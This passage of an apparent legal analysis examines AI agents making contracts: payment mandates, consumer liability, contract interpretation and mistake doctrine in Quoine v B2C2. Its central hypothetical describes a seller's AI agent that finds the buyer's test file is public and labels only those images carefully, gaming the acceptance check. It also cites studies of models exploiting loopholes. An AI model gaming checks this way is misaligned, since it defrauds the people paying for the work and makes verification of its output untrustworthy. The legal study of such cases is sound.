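A valid signature may also come from someone with no right to give it. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who bears legal responsibility or whether anyone validly granted the authority. For example, an employee could approve a mandate with a fingerprint even though the company never allowed them to spend its money. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists the questions to answer in such disputes: who is behind an action,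 on whose behalf they act, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had and where it ended. A mandate shows the agent's authority and its limits fairly well, but it identifies the person behind the action only if someone can trace the signing key to that person.

Mandates might also narrow apparent authority, since a seller who has seen a signed limit cannot reasonably believe that the agent may exceed it. But AP2 shows each company only the conditions it needs to check. The seller checks the items, while the companies that handle the payment check the price ceiling. If an agent with a ceiling of $12,000 agreed to pay $15,000, those companies should refuse the payment. Unless the seller also processes its own payments, it could still argue that it had never seen the ceiling and had a contract for $15,000.

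The specification does not cover several practical matters, including how long to keep the records, how to retrieve them and how to decide the dispute. It also does not cover the case where one agent passes its mandate to another, which may become common as agents delegate work to other agents.

### Who pays when a consumer's agent oversteps

American law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised payments, but Congress wrote the definitions long before software agents existed. For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cap the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised if a person other than the cardholder uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder receives no benefit.

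Debit cards and bank transfers fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E. A payment is unauthorised under these rules if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. If a debit card is stolen, the consumer is liable for at most $50 if they report it promptly and up to $500 if they report it late. Liability can be unlimited for transfers made after the consumer has left a statement unchallenged for 60 days. A payment by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or code does not count as unauthorised unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person is no longer authorised.

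The shirt buyer's case doesn't clearly meet either definition. If the software is a tool, the consumer made the payment, not another person. If the agent's provider counts as the other person, the debit rule probably still doesn't cover the payment, because the consumer gave the provider access. The credit rule has no such exclusion, but the provider may have had apparent authority. A consumer whose own agent disobeys may be worse off than one whose card is stolen. Courts or regulators could interpret the definitions more in the consumer's favour, and the consumer can still use the ordinary dispute process for cards.

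Fortune (2026) reported that on 14 April 2026 American Express announced developer tools and protection for erroneous purchases by registered agents. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover US cards and require the registered agent to send the company the customer's authenticated purchase intent. If the purchase departs from that intent, the customer must first try to return the goods. The protection then covers the full charge and other reasonable costs. American Express may refuse a claim if the intent was expressed in subjective terms such as "best" or "really nice". It described the protection as a future benefit, and as of 14 April 2026 its specification for registering agents was still under development.

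These terms would help a customer who asked for a blue shirt and received a red one. They would help much less if the customer had not asked for a shirt at all, because an agent with permission only to search has no purchase intent to send. American Express plans to let agents pay only after the customer has approved a purchase, which would work better in that case because the charge should never go through.

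The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill numbered S. 5051, would impose duties on some of these agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. It lapses in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Sen. Warner's office (2026) presents it as a way to make AI markets competitive and trustworthy. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the bill would require covered platforms to let users delegate their access to agents. Providers of agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission, and the agents would owe users duties like those of a fiduciary, which could not be waived by contract.

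The U.S. Senate discussion draft of June 2026 sets out such duties. An agent could not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request, and it could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission. The draft would apply to platforms with more than 50 million American customers. It would also make a provider answerable for a "pattern or practice" of violations, but one unwanted purchase would probably not be enough. Tech Policy Press commented that the privacy and security protections the draft depends on did not yet exist.

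The introduced bill also generally requires real-time records, and it directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to find or develop standards for verifying delegation. But as Fortune points out, it does not expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems. The shirt buyer could obtain the agent's log and still be unable to connect it to the retailer's charge.

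### Authority in the labelling deal

None of these consumer protections would help the buyer in the labelling deal, which is a company that paid through an escrow contract. It also has little to gain from disputing its agent's authority. The agent ordered the right number of images and stayed within its budget. If the company had put its instruction into an AP2 mandate, the result would have looked like this:

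| Part of the instruction | Closest condition in AP2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Have 10,000 images labelled | Acceptable item and quantity | Met |
| Spend no more than $12,000 | Range for the amount | Met |
| Label them accurately | None | Not checked |

AP2 lets developers add new kinds of condition, but each needs a procedure for testing it. The obvious way to test accuracy is by a score on a test file, which is the term that failed in this deal. The checks also take place at checkout, before the seller has labelled anything.

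The buyer would probably fail if it argued that an agent instructed to buy accurate labels had no authority to accept a public test file. Authority to buy something normally includes authority to settle the usual details, such as an acceptance test, and a poor choice within that authority still binds the principal. Even if a court disagreed, the buyer had funded the agent and let it negotiate, so the seller had good reason to think the agent could agree to a test. The seller's agent knew that the file was public, but it could know that the test was weak without knowing that the buyer's agent had no power to accept it.

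The same rules apply to the seller, which cannot disown the labels because its agent chose the shortcut and nobody at the company knew. It is harder to decide whether information held by the agent counts as the company's knowledge, which matters if the buyer tries to undo the bargain for mistake. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on a party's state of mind but left the matter to judges.

The two companies therefore have a valid contract, and the buyer cannot get its $12,000 back by blaming its own agent. The buyer has to show that the contract required more than a good score on 500 images, or find a ground for undoing the contract.

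## Deciding whether code, text or purpose sets the terms

The two companies in the labelling deal have a contract but disagree about what it required. The seller thinks it owed a score of 95% on 500 images, while the buyer thinks the seller owed accurate labels on 10,000. Lawyers call this a question of interpretation, and it is worth settling before anyone tries to undo the deal, because a buyer who can show that the seller broke the contract has a claim without undoing anything.

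Some people hold that the code is the whole agreement. Others hold that the code only carries out an agreement the parties made in words and conduct. A third view is that purpose and good faith limit both words and code, and a fourth is that the parties should choose which of these sets the terms. There is little case law on the question. Klass notes in *How to Interpret a Vending Machine* (2023) that scholars disagree even about whether a smart contract's code is comparable to a written contract.

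### Two meanings of "code is law"

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig used the phrase "code is law" in 2000 to describe how software controls what people can do online. Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes (2026), in *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law*, explain that Lessig counted code as one of four constraints on behaviour, along with law, markets and social norms. A website that rejects short passwords constrains its users very effectively, but a user who finds a workaround does not thereby gain a right to use it.

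The phrase later became a slogan with a different meaning, that whatever the code permits is allowed. Myers's *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* describes its early popularity among users of Ethereum, a blockchain designed to run smart contracts. If the slogan is right, whoever drained The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, was entitled to the money. Defendants have since made similar arguments in criminal trials.

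The slogan does not follow from Lessig's description. Once the oracle in the labelling deal reported 98%, the buyer could not stop the payment, but whether the seller may keep the money is a separate question. Reyes and her co-authors, two law professors and a partner at the law firm Winston & Strawn, explain the difference using the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's account of law. For Hart, a legal system has primary rules, which impose duties and confer rights, and secondary rules for identifying, changing and applying the primary ones. A rule is legally valid if the secondary rules recognise its source. Moving money reliably does not give a program such a source.

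The participants in bZx DAO organised their venture through smart contracts alone and believed this protected them from personal liability. According to Reyes and colleagues, a court treated the venture as a general partnership, which exposed each participant to liability for a $55 million hack.

The law can nevertheless give code legal force. A 2022 addition to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for American states, defines "control" of a digital asset by what its holder is technically able to do, and gives clean title to some buyers who obtain control. The title of Byrne (2023), *In DeFi, code is not law; code is a source of law*, takes a similar middle position. Ződi and Bódig, in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, also doubt that code will replace law, and expect practical problems in balancing the two as ways of controlling behaviour.

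A seller can accept Hart's theory and still argue that code should be enforced as written because these two parties agreed to accept whatever this program did. That is an ordinary claim about a contract, and it does not require code to be law in general.

### The code is the whole agreement

The argument for this view has three premises:

1. The code is public, so both sides can read it before they pay.
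2. Anyone who sends money to the program accepts whatever it does.
3. Computers execute the program in the same way for everyone, so neither side has to trust a judge to interpret it.

If all three are true, the result of running the code is what the parties agreed to. Xu adds the premise that nobody can sue a software agent or make it testify, so the code has to enforce the agreement. *Smart Contracts: Doctrinal Restoration and a Synthesized Theory of Contract Law* defends automatic execution as a way to prevent opportunistic breach without relying on trust or courts. Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, makes the weaker claim that smart contracts are a form of self-help arranged in advance, which courts should not discourage, although they may need to police some unconscionable examples.

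People can read code without seeing what it will do, which is a problem for the first premise. *Transactional Scripts in Contract Stacks* (Cohney and Hoffman, 2020) describes a platform called Edgeware, whose users locked up cryptocurrency in return for later voting rights. Investors had committed nearly $300 million by July 2019, when someone noticed that one line of the carefully audited program could have frozen their money permanently. Nobody lost anything, but it would be odd to say the investors had agreed to a freeze that the auditors had missed.

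A defender can reply that every user knows code may contain bugs and someone has to bear the risk. This reply is stronger now than in 2019, because an agent can inspect a program far more cheaply than a human auditor can. But inspecting the code would not have helped the buyer in the labelling deal, because nothing in the program would have revealed the weakness, which was that the test file was public.

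The second premise leaves out the promises that persuade people to pay. Cohney and Hoffman describe an audit they carried out earlier with other colleagues of initial coin offerings, in which projects sold new tokens to the public. The auditors could find no limit on the supply of tokens in the code of more than 20% of the projects that had promised one. Of 36 projects that promised vesting restrictions, which delay when insiders can take or sell their tokens, 25 had not coded them. The auditors also found 12 projects in which a central party could change how the token worked, and only four of these had disclosed it.

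If the code were the whole agreement, none of these projects would have broken a promise. Holding buyers responsible for reading the code would let a promoter make a promise in English and withdraw it in a programming language that few buyers read.

Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, disputes the third premise by arguing that no program determines its own meaning. The expression 3/2 gives 1 in version 2.7.15 of the programming language Python and 1.5 in version 3.7.1, so the answer is certain only after people have agreed which version they are using. The users of a blockchain can likewise upgrade its rules, or disagree about an upgrade and split the chain in two. A trader who avoids judges therefore still has to trust the people who run the chain and, if the contract relies on an oracle, whoever operates the oracle. In Grimmelmann's example, an oracle that decides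 whether a seller has delivered "chicken" also decides what "chicken" means for that contract.

This refutes the claim that nobody has to trust an interpreter, but it doesn't show that code is usually unclear. Grimmelmann accepts that smart contracts may prove more predictable than legal ones. On most days nobody changes the rules of the chain, and any competent programmer would have predicted what the labelling contract did with a reported score of 98%.

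Xu's extra premise matters less than it seems, because the buyer can sue the company behind the agent. If nobody can identify that company, the buyer is unlikely to recover anything, no matter how a court interprets the deal.

The remaining argument is about certainty. Sellers want to spend the payments they receive, which is risky if a court can reopen every deal. That risk is real, and honest sellers bear it too. But a later order to repay does not stop the code from running, so the parties still get fast, automatic payment and lose only the assurance that nobody will ever ask for the money back.

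### The code only performs the agreement

On this view, a contract consists of what the parties communicated to each other, and a program that moves money is not a promise. The terms are therefore in the words and dealings around the code, and the code either carries them out correctly or does not. Similarly, the chip in a credit card helps carry out agreements among the cardholder, the card company and the merchant, but nobody would examine it to find out the interest rate.

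A Singapore court reasoned along these lines in *B2C2 v Quoine* (2019), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The trading platform reversed the trades, but its terms described completed orders as irreversible, and the court enforced those terms. The platform also relied on a separate risk statement that mentioned reversing trades, which the court refused to apply because the terms had not incorporated it. As Cohney and Hoffman read the case, the judge considered what the code permitted, and why, only where the written terms did not settle the question.

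People can use code to state terms as well as to carry them out, which is the objection to treating code only as performance. Contract law has long allowed parties to use private or technical language. Cohney and Hoffman cite an Oregon court that read "minimum 50%" to include 49.5%, and an English court that admitted evidence that "thousand" meant 1,200 in a particular contract. If two companies put their payment schedule only in a program, it makes little sense to say the program just performs the schedule, since no separate schedule exists.

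Cohney and Hoffman accept this objection for public code. The users of a public blockchain can all inspect the program, and many of them call it a contract. The two authors also think that lawyers will start reading code if it has legal effect. They therefore treat the agreement as a "contract stack", a set of layers that includes the written terms, the project's published description, its more definite public statements, the comments that programmers leave in the code, and the code itself. They propose four default rules:

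- Count everything the parties shared about their intentions, including the code.
- Read the layers as consistent where possible.
- Where they conflict, prefer ordinary language to code, and code that people can read to the version that only the machine uses.
- If the written contract refers to the code, read narrowly any clause that tries to exclude other evidence of what the parties meant.

The main reasons given for ranking ordinary language above code are that it is easier to read and that the opposite rule would reward people who promise one thing in text and write code that does another. But a stray tweet or a joke in a code comment should not override carefully maintained code, and a line of code deserves more weight if the written contract cites it by number.

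An incident at Synthetix, a trading platform, shows how much room these rules leave for interpretation. In June 2019, an oracle supplied a wrong exchange rate, and a bot used it to buy tokens with a market value of $1 billion for about $1,000. The bot's owner reversed the trades in return for a reward, so no court had to decide who was right. A comment in the code described the platform's rates as the "current market value" of each asset, while the software licence disclaimed all warranties. Cohney and Hoffman rank the comment above the licence and conclude that Synthetix probably bore the risk of bad data. But the comment could equally support Synthetix, since a trader who paid $1,000 for $1 billion of tokens did not trade at the current market value. A court that ranked the comment first would still have to interpret it.

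### What code means to a "reasonable coder"

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, proposes a test for interpreting terms that exist only in code. Its *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) suggests asking what the term would mean to a reasonable person who knows the programming language. This "reasonable coder" would consider what the code appeared to instruct the computer to do. According to Slaughter and May's *UK Law Commission confirms flexibility of the common law*, expert coders could help a court much as translators do with a contract in a foreign language. The court would still decide what the code means. The Law Commission thought judges could develop the law in this way without a new statute.

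The Commission rejects the alternative view that code means whatever it does when it runs, because no program could then depart from the agreement. In its example, Alice and Bob make a contract entirely in code, which is supposed to transfer 10 ether, Ethereum's currency, from Bob to Alice every week. An unforeseen upgrade to the programming language causes the program to transfer only five in the third week. If the code means what it does, Bob owed only five that week. Under the Commission's test, Alice can call an expert to testify that the code appeared to instruct a transfer of 10. Bob can still argue that he promised 10 only while the platform was working normally.

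The test also allows a court to consider context. The Commission cites *HMRC v Tooth*, a 2021 UK Supreme Court case. A taxpayer had entered a loss in the wrong box of his tax return and explained this in a free-text box, which the tax authority's computer could not read. The authority wanted the court to interpret each entry alone, as the computer had. The court refused, because a document in English means the same thing when a machine reads it. But the judges expressly excluded documents in computer language from this reasoning, so the case supports the Commission only by analogy.

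The Commission's test is limited when the terms exist only in machine code that no person can read. In that case, the Commission accepts that the code simply means what it does. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills notes that the test may also cause problems for consumer contracts. It holds people to what an expert would have understood, and most consumers are not experts.

Slaughter and May report that the Commission thinks commercial contracts are unlikely to be written entirely in code, because they are too complex and nuanced. Agents might change that, since two programs can settle terms without an English version. But most current agents use language models and negotiate in ordinary words, so there will usually be a text to consult.

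The test has a more basic limit in disputes about literal exploitation. It can reveal a difference between what the code appeared to instruct and what the computer did, but a seller who exploits a term literally relies on there being no difference.

### Strict reading and reading in context

Lawyers disagreed about how to interpret contracts long before smart contracts existed. Under the textual, or formalist, approach, a court applies the words of a contract if it finds them clear. New York's courts generally take this approach and admit outside evidence of what the parties intended only if the agreement is unclear. This lets businesses predict the result from the document and makes it hard for a party who regrets a deal to invent a new meaning for it.

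The contextual approach assumes that words have no meaning apart from the circumstances in which they are used. Roger Traynor, a judge on California's highest court, argued in 1968 that words, unlike the symbols of algebra, have no fixed referents. Grimmelmann quotes him and adds that algebraic symbols have no fixed referents either. A court that takes this approach looks at the parties' negotiations, their past dealings and the customs of their trade before it decides whether the words are clear.

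Looking at context doesn't always help the party who complains. In a New York federal case, a buyer ordered 100,000 pounds of frozen chicken and expected young birds suitable for broiling and frying. The seller thought any chicken would satisfy the contract. The court considered dictionaries, negotiations in English and German, trade usage, government standards and market prices, and found evidence on both sides. The buyer lost because it had to prove the narrower meaning and had not done so.

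Cohney and Hoffman prefer the contextual approach for blockchain deals because fraud and incoherent drafting have been common in them. Their argument is weaker for two experienced companies that negotiated a short, clear acceptance test. Those companies might reasonably prefer a court that looks only at the test itself.

### Purpose and good faith

Some lawyers would go beyond interpreting the words and ask whether a party used them fairly. They argue that because every contract has gaps, each side relies on the other not to use those gaps to deprive it of what it is paying for. In their view, the law should protect that reliance because the price reflects it.

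American courts imply a duty of good faith and fair dealing in every contract. English law has no such general duty, although its courts imply one in some contracts. As Reyes and colleagues point out, code cannot supply the judgement that good faith requires, because whether someone acted in good faith depends on circumstances that nobody listed in advance.

Critics reply that judges may use purpose to rewrite a deal. They argue that the two sides wanted different things, and that a court should not give a buyer a better test than the one the buyer negotiated. This objection is serious if "purpose" means whatever the buyer privately hoped for. It has less force if a court judges purpose as a reasonable person would, because a seller may dislike a test and still know why the buyer asked for it.

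American courts generally do not use the duty of good faith to override an express term, and the duty applies to performing and enforcing a contract, not to negotiating it. A seller therefore does not breach it by driving a hard bargain over the pass mark, but may breach it by agreeing to a test and then arranging the work to defeat that test.

How much courts should help probably depends on the deal. Klass describes smart contracts as useful tools that embody an "anemic" form of sociability compared with the trusting relationships contract law is designed for. That may be enough for two strangers swapping tokens once, but a company that pays for 10,000 pieces of work and can check only a few relies much more on the seller's conduct.

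### Letting the parties choose

Perhaps the parties should decide whether code, text or purpose prevails, since they know their own business. The law already lets people make many of their own rules by contract. They can agree, for example, that the execution of a smart contract counts as proper performance. On this view, a court should enforce the parties' choice and apply its own rule only if they said nothing.

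Reyes and colleagues accept the idea but insist that code cannot override mandatory rules or remove a fiduciary's duties, and that the parties cannot use it to shut out the courts altogether. Cohney and Hoffman would also limit clauses that exclude evidence. If the written contract refers to the code, for instance, a party cannot treat the code as irrelevant.

A more practical objection is that one party may have no real choice, because the other often writes the terms. A seller who has noticed a gap has good reason to ask for a clause that makes the code final. Delegating the choice to an agent may not help. Many buying agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulated markets took the first offer they received, and an agent that does this may not examine a clause about interpretation either. The reply is that courts routinely hold people to terms they did not read, and that a judge who knows nothing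 about image labelling may choose worse than the parties' agents would.

### When searching and arguing are both cheap

The case for strict reading depends partly on the cost of finding loopholes. When a lawyer had to look for them by hand, most counterparties did not bother, so holding people to their exact words did limited damage. Agents search far more cheaply. The GPT-5 scan by Xiao and colleagues cost about $1.22 per smart contract.

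The best argument for keeping a strict rule is that the buyer can search for gaps in the test as easily as the seller can. Before the buyer signs, its agent could pretend to be a dishonest seller and try to pass the test without doing the work. But the buyer has to close every serious gap, while the seller needs only one. A strict rule will therefore probably shift more losses to whoever relies on the test, even if both sides use equally good agents.

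Reading terms in context works best when few people will pay to argue for a meaning they never had in mind. In a $12,000 deal, legal fees would once have deterred many such arguments. A model can now search thousands of messages, trade glossaries and code comments for anything that supports its principal and turn the results into a plausible brief. A buyer who received good labels but later found a cheaper supplier could use a model to argue that "accuracy" had always meant something stricter.

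The best response is probably to restrict the evidence rather than choose between text and context on cost alone. Cohney and Hoffman would look for the best public account of what the parties jointly intended when they committed to the deal. A court could use the price, the design of the test and the messages the agents exchanged, because both sides could see them before any dispute arose. It would give little or no weight to the buyer's private instruction or to an agent's later explanation of what it meant. Cohney and Hoffman also quote a useful principle from the contracts scholar Arthur Corbin: the stranger the proposed meaning, the more convincing the evidence for it must be.

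Agents that keep complete logs would make such evidence easier to find, but they could also insert self-serving remarks into a long negotiation and rely on them later. A court might ignore a remark that the other side had no good reason to notice or answer.

### The labelling deal under each view

The text and the code of the labelling deal agree, so a rule that ranks one above the other does not decide it.

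| View | What decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The code is the whole agreement | Whether the program ran as written | Seller keeps the $12,000 |
| The code only performs the agreement, strict reading | The words "at least 95%" on the agreed test file | Seller wins |
| The code only performs the agreement, reading in context | Whether "labelled images" meant correctly labelled ones | Uncertain, leaning towards the buyer |
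| Purpose and good faith limit both | Whether the seller defeated the test while performing | Buyer probably wins |
| The parties should choose | Whether they agreed on a rule | They did not, so a court applies its default |

The buyer's best argument about the wording is that the test was a way of checking the 10,000 labelled images it had ordered, not a definition of them. The buyer then has no need to contest the 95% term, and the dispute depends on what "labelled" means, much as the poultry case depended on what "chicken" meant. In the broad sense, an image of a bicycle with the label "car" is a labelled image, but in the narrow sense the label has to be correct, since no one would pay for a wrong one.

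The price supports the narrow sense. The buyer was paying $24 per image if the seller had to label only the 500 test images with care, and $1.20 per image if it had to label all 10,000 that way. The agents also took the test file from the order itself, which makes sense if they meant it as a sample. Both sides knew these facts when they made the deal, so the buyer is not inventing a purpose afterwards.

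The seller could reasonably reply that the parties set one standard of accuracy, applied it to one file, and could easily have required all 10,000 labels to meet it. The buyer would have to prove its reading, as the chicken buyer had to, and might fail for the same reason.

Its argument from good faith is better, because it concerns what the seller did after the agreement. The seller's agent identified the test images and took care only with those. No term allowed it to treat them differently, so a court could find a breach without overriding any term. An American court would probably do so. An English court would have to find a duty of good faith in this particular contract, or reach the same result by interpreting its words.

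Even with a finding of breach, the buyer might not recover the whole $12,000. At 95% accuracy, the order would have contained 9,500 correct labels, but the buyer received 6,190. A price reduction in proportion to the shortfall would be about $4,180, and the buyer could also claim the cost of checking the images again. To recover the full price, the buyer would probably have to show that the labels were useless to it or find a ground for undoing the contract.

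## Undoing a bargain made by mistake

A buyer who loses a dispute over what a contract meant can still try to undo the contract, usually by claiming mistake. Courts rarely agree, because almost everyone who regrets a deal was wrong about something. They are more willing when one side was mistaken and the other knew it, which lawyers call unilateral mistake. When two programs made the contract, it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

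The leading decision is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which the Singapore Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price.

### How 309 ether sold for 3,092 bitcoin

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, keeping offers to buy and sell open so that others could always trade. One of its programs placed these offers using prices collected from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to update this program, which lost its access to outside prices and stopped placing offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Alerts for this kind of failure were switched off. Over the next six days, other users took up nearly all the remaining offers.

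Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software continually estimated the cost of closing their positions at the prices on offer. So few offers were left that, by this estimate, the two customers might be unable to repay their loans. On the night of 19 April, the software therefore began buying ether on their behalf at the best available price.

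That price came from B2C2, a trading company whose software normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, realised that the software would fail if there were no orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. The trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), refers to seven trades, while the majority on appeal counted 13. The exchange sold about 3,000 bitcoin in Pulsar's name, although Pulsar had only about 13.5.

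Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won at trial, then again on appeal by four judges to one. The trial judge refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much since the trades, and left damages for a later hearing.

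Quoine's main defence was mistake. It argued that Pulsar and Tomita would never knowingly have paid 250 times the market price, so their contracts with B2C2 were invalid and Quoine was right to cancel them.

### The majority's test

Singapore law has two forms of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void, meaning it never existed, if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew this. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, makes a contract voidable, meaning it stands until a court sets it aside. This requires unconscionable conduct by the other party, who need not have known of the mistake but ought to have. English judges have doubted whether the equitable form exists in their law.

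The majority first considered what the mistake was about. At common law, a mistake can make a contract void if it concerns a term, but not if it is only a mistaken assumption about the surrounding circumstances. Both programs had worked as designed. B2C2's program offered ether at 10 bitcoin, and the exchange's program accepted the best price available. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly, which was not a term of their contracts with B2C2. This defeated the common-law defence, but the judges also examined B2C2's knowledge in case the mistake did count.

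The programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), and no person knew of the trades as they happened. The judges therefore looked at the knowledge of Boonen, the programmer who had decided how B2C2's software would respond.

The relevant period for knowledge of a mistake runs from the writing of the program until the contract is made. It covers someone who learns of a mistake after the program is written and leaves it running to profit from the mistake. Knowledge gained after the trade does not count, so Boonen's email did not count against him.

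Critics of the trial judgment had objected that no programmer can know of a mistake that has not happened yet, so anyone who traded through a program would be immune. The majority replied that the programmer need only have thought of that type of mistake. The question was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that nobody would accept his fallback price except by mistake. A court can infer actual knowledge from the circumstances, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing.

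*For what purpose?* The programmer must also have been acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

Boonen's conduct did not meet this test. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. He had started with a much higher price, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. He thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might come about. The judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister.

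The word "ever" makes this test hard for the party claiming mistake to meet. A programmer can usually defeat the claim by giving one plausible reason, other than mistake, why somebody might accept an absurd price.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed with the majority on most points, including that the mistake did not concern a term. But he would have set the trades aside in equity.

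Mance argued that the majority had left out the evidence that usually settles such cases. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the market will recognise the slip. The majority assessed what Boonen knew when he wrote the program, before there were any market circumstances to compare the price with. Mance would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening that night would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a fundamental error. B2C2 itself recognised the error as soon as it saw the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and using them does not mean accepting whatever they do when a system has obviously broken down.

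Equity suited this approach because it lets a court refuse to set a contract aside if doing so would harm an innocent third party. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before the reversal, but nobody argued that these sales prevented it. Mance did not treat Quoine's carelessness as decisive, since the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He thought keeping a windfall that one knows came from an error can be as unconscionable as helping to cause the error.

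The majority thought it artificial to imagine a trader inspecting the deal at the last moment, because the parties had chosen a method of trading that didn't allow this and had not bargained for a right to review the results. This reasoning is good when a price is merely bad, but weaker when the price is 250 times the market rate. People automate trading for speed, not to take on the risk that an exchange has failed to update its passwords. Mance's approach probably gives the fairer result on these facts, but he doesn't say how far a price must be from the market before the error is obvious.

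### A rule with a number in it

American stock exchanges handle mistaken trades through "clearly erroneous" trade rules. An exchange can cancel a trade, without proof of what either side knew, if the price differs by more than a set percentage from a reference price, usually that of the last sale before the trade.

The best-known use of these rules followed the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, describes how a mutual fund's algorithm sold an unusually large number of futures contracts. High-frequency traders bought at first but then added to the selling, and the Dow Jones index fell by nine percent. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash. The decision covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

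The exchanges chose the 60% figure after the event, so traders could not have known that a purchase at 61% below the earlier price would be cancelled while one at 59% below would stand. In September 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved thresholds fixed in advance, such as 30% for events involving more than 20 stocks.

Any of these thresholds would have cancelled the Quoine trades. The majority said Quoine's own risk statement would not have cancelled them even if it had been part of the contract, because it covered only prices the system had garbled, not a price the seller had intended. The judges also disliked letting an exchange cancel other people's trades because it thought them unreasonable. A published percentage largely meets that objection, since everyone knows the limit before trading.

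Fixed rules have drawbacks too. A trader who buys during a crash and quickly resells may have the purchase cancelled and still have to deliver the shares. More importantly for software agents, the rule needs a reference price. A large company's shares have one at almost every moment of the trading day, but an order for 10,000 image labels usually has none.

### When the agent is a language model

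The majority's test applies to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop for systems that could be said to have minds of their own, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* (Tan, 2022) examines that gap. Tan classes a neural network as deterministic if it stops learning once deployed, and as non-deterministic if it keeps adjusting itself, so that it may later respond differently to the same input.

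Many language-model agents would be deterministic by this definition, even though their answers may vary from run to run, because developers usually fix a model's internal settings before releasing it. But the classification does not solve the problem. A court could ask Boonen why he chose the number 10. When an agent built on a language model looks for a published test file, probably nobody at the company using it or the laboratory that trained it decided that it should. A court that considered only the programmer's purpose would find none, and the other side's mistake would almost never matter. Tan similarly expects actual knowledge to be hard to prove in such cases, and wants to stop parties from using unpredictability to escape the doctrine.

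One solution is to consider what the company that deployed the agent knew. This is a small step from *Quoine*, where the majority already counted the knowledge of a person running the program. The rule on state of mind that UNCITRAL considered but did not adopt was similar, and would have been based on the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. A rule based on the company's knowledge would cover a company that told its agent to look for weak acceptance tests, but it would also reward companies for not supervising their agents. The principle about ignoring the obvious helps only if the company had a real reason to suspect a mistake, for instance because its agent had exploited other buyers' tests before.

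A court could instead treat the agent's logged reasoning as evidence of what its principal knew. If a human employee handling a sale notices the buyer's error, the law normally treats the employer as knowing about it. A similar rule for software would stop companies from gaining an advantage by replacing employees with software. Useful logs may well exist, since the models in Choi and colleagues' tests wrote out their reasoning about the loopholes they used. However, a model's written reasoning can omit what led to its decision. The company may also control the log, and would have a reason to keep as little of it as possible. UNCITRAL's guide notes that the parties may not have access to such information if a third party runs the system.

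Mance's reasonable-trader test avoids both problems, because a court does not have to find a state of mind in the software and nobody can defeat the test by deleting a log. The test works well for prices but is harder to apply to other terms, because a trader who sees an unusual term may not be able to tell whether the other side intended it.

Dhanoa also thinks the Singapore courts were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge. He suggests first asking, as the Restatement (Second) of Contracts (a summary of American law) does, whether the mistaken party accepted the risk of this outcome. A party can do so by agreement, or by going ahead knowing that its information is limited. Someone who lets an agent trade unsupervised has presumably accepted the risk of ordinary bad bargains. It is much less clear that they have also accepted the risk of the other side exploiting an error it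 has noticed.

A court should probably start with the log and apply the reasonable trader standard when the log is missing or uninformative. It could also hold a missing log against a company that deleted it without good reason. The deployer's own knowledge should still count, but a test based on that alone would be too easy to avoid.

### Statutes on errors and unexpected actions

In the United States, section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) has a narrow rule for errors. Suppose a person mistakenly orders 1,000 shirts instead of 10 from a shop's software agent, and the agent gives no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The person can avoid the order by promptly telling the shop and taking reasonable steps to return the goods. The Maine Legislature's version of the section, *Effect of change or error*, also requires that the person has not used or benefited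 from the goods. The parties cannot remove this right by agreement.

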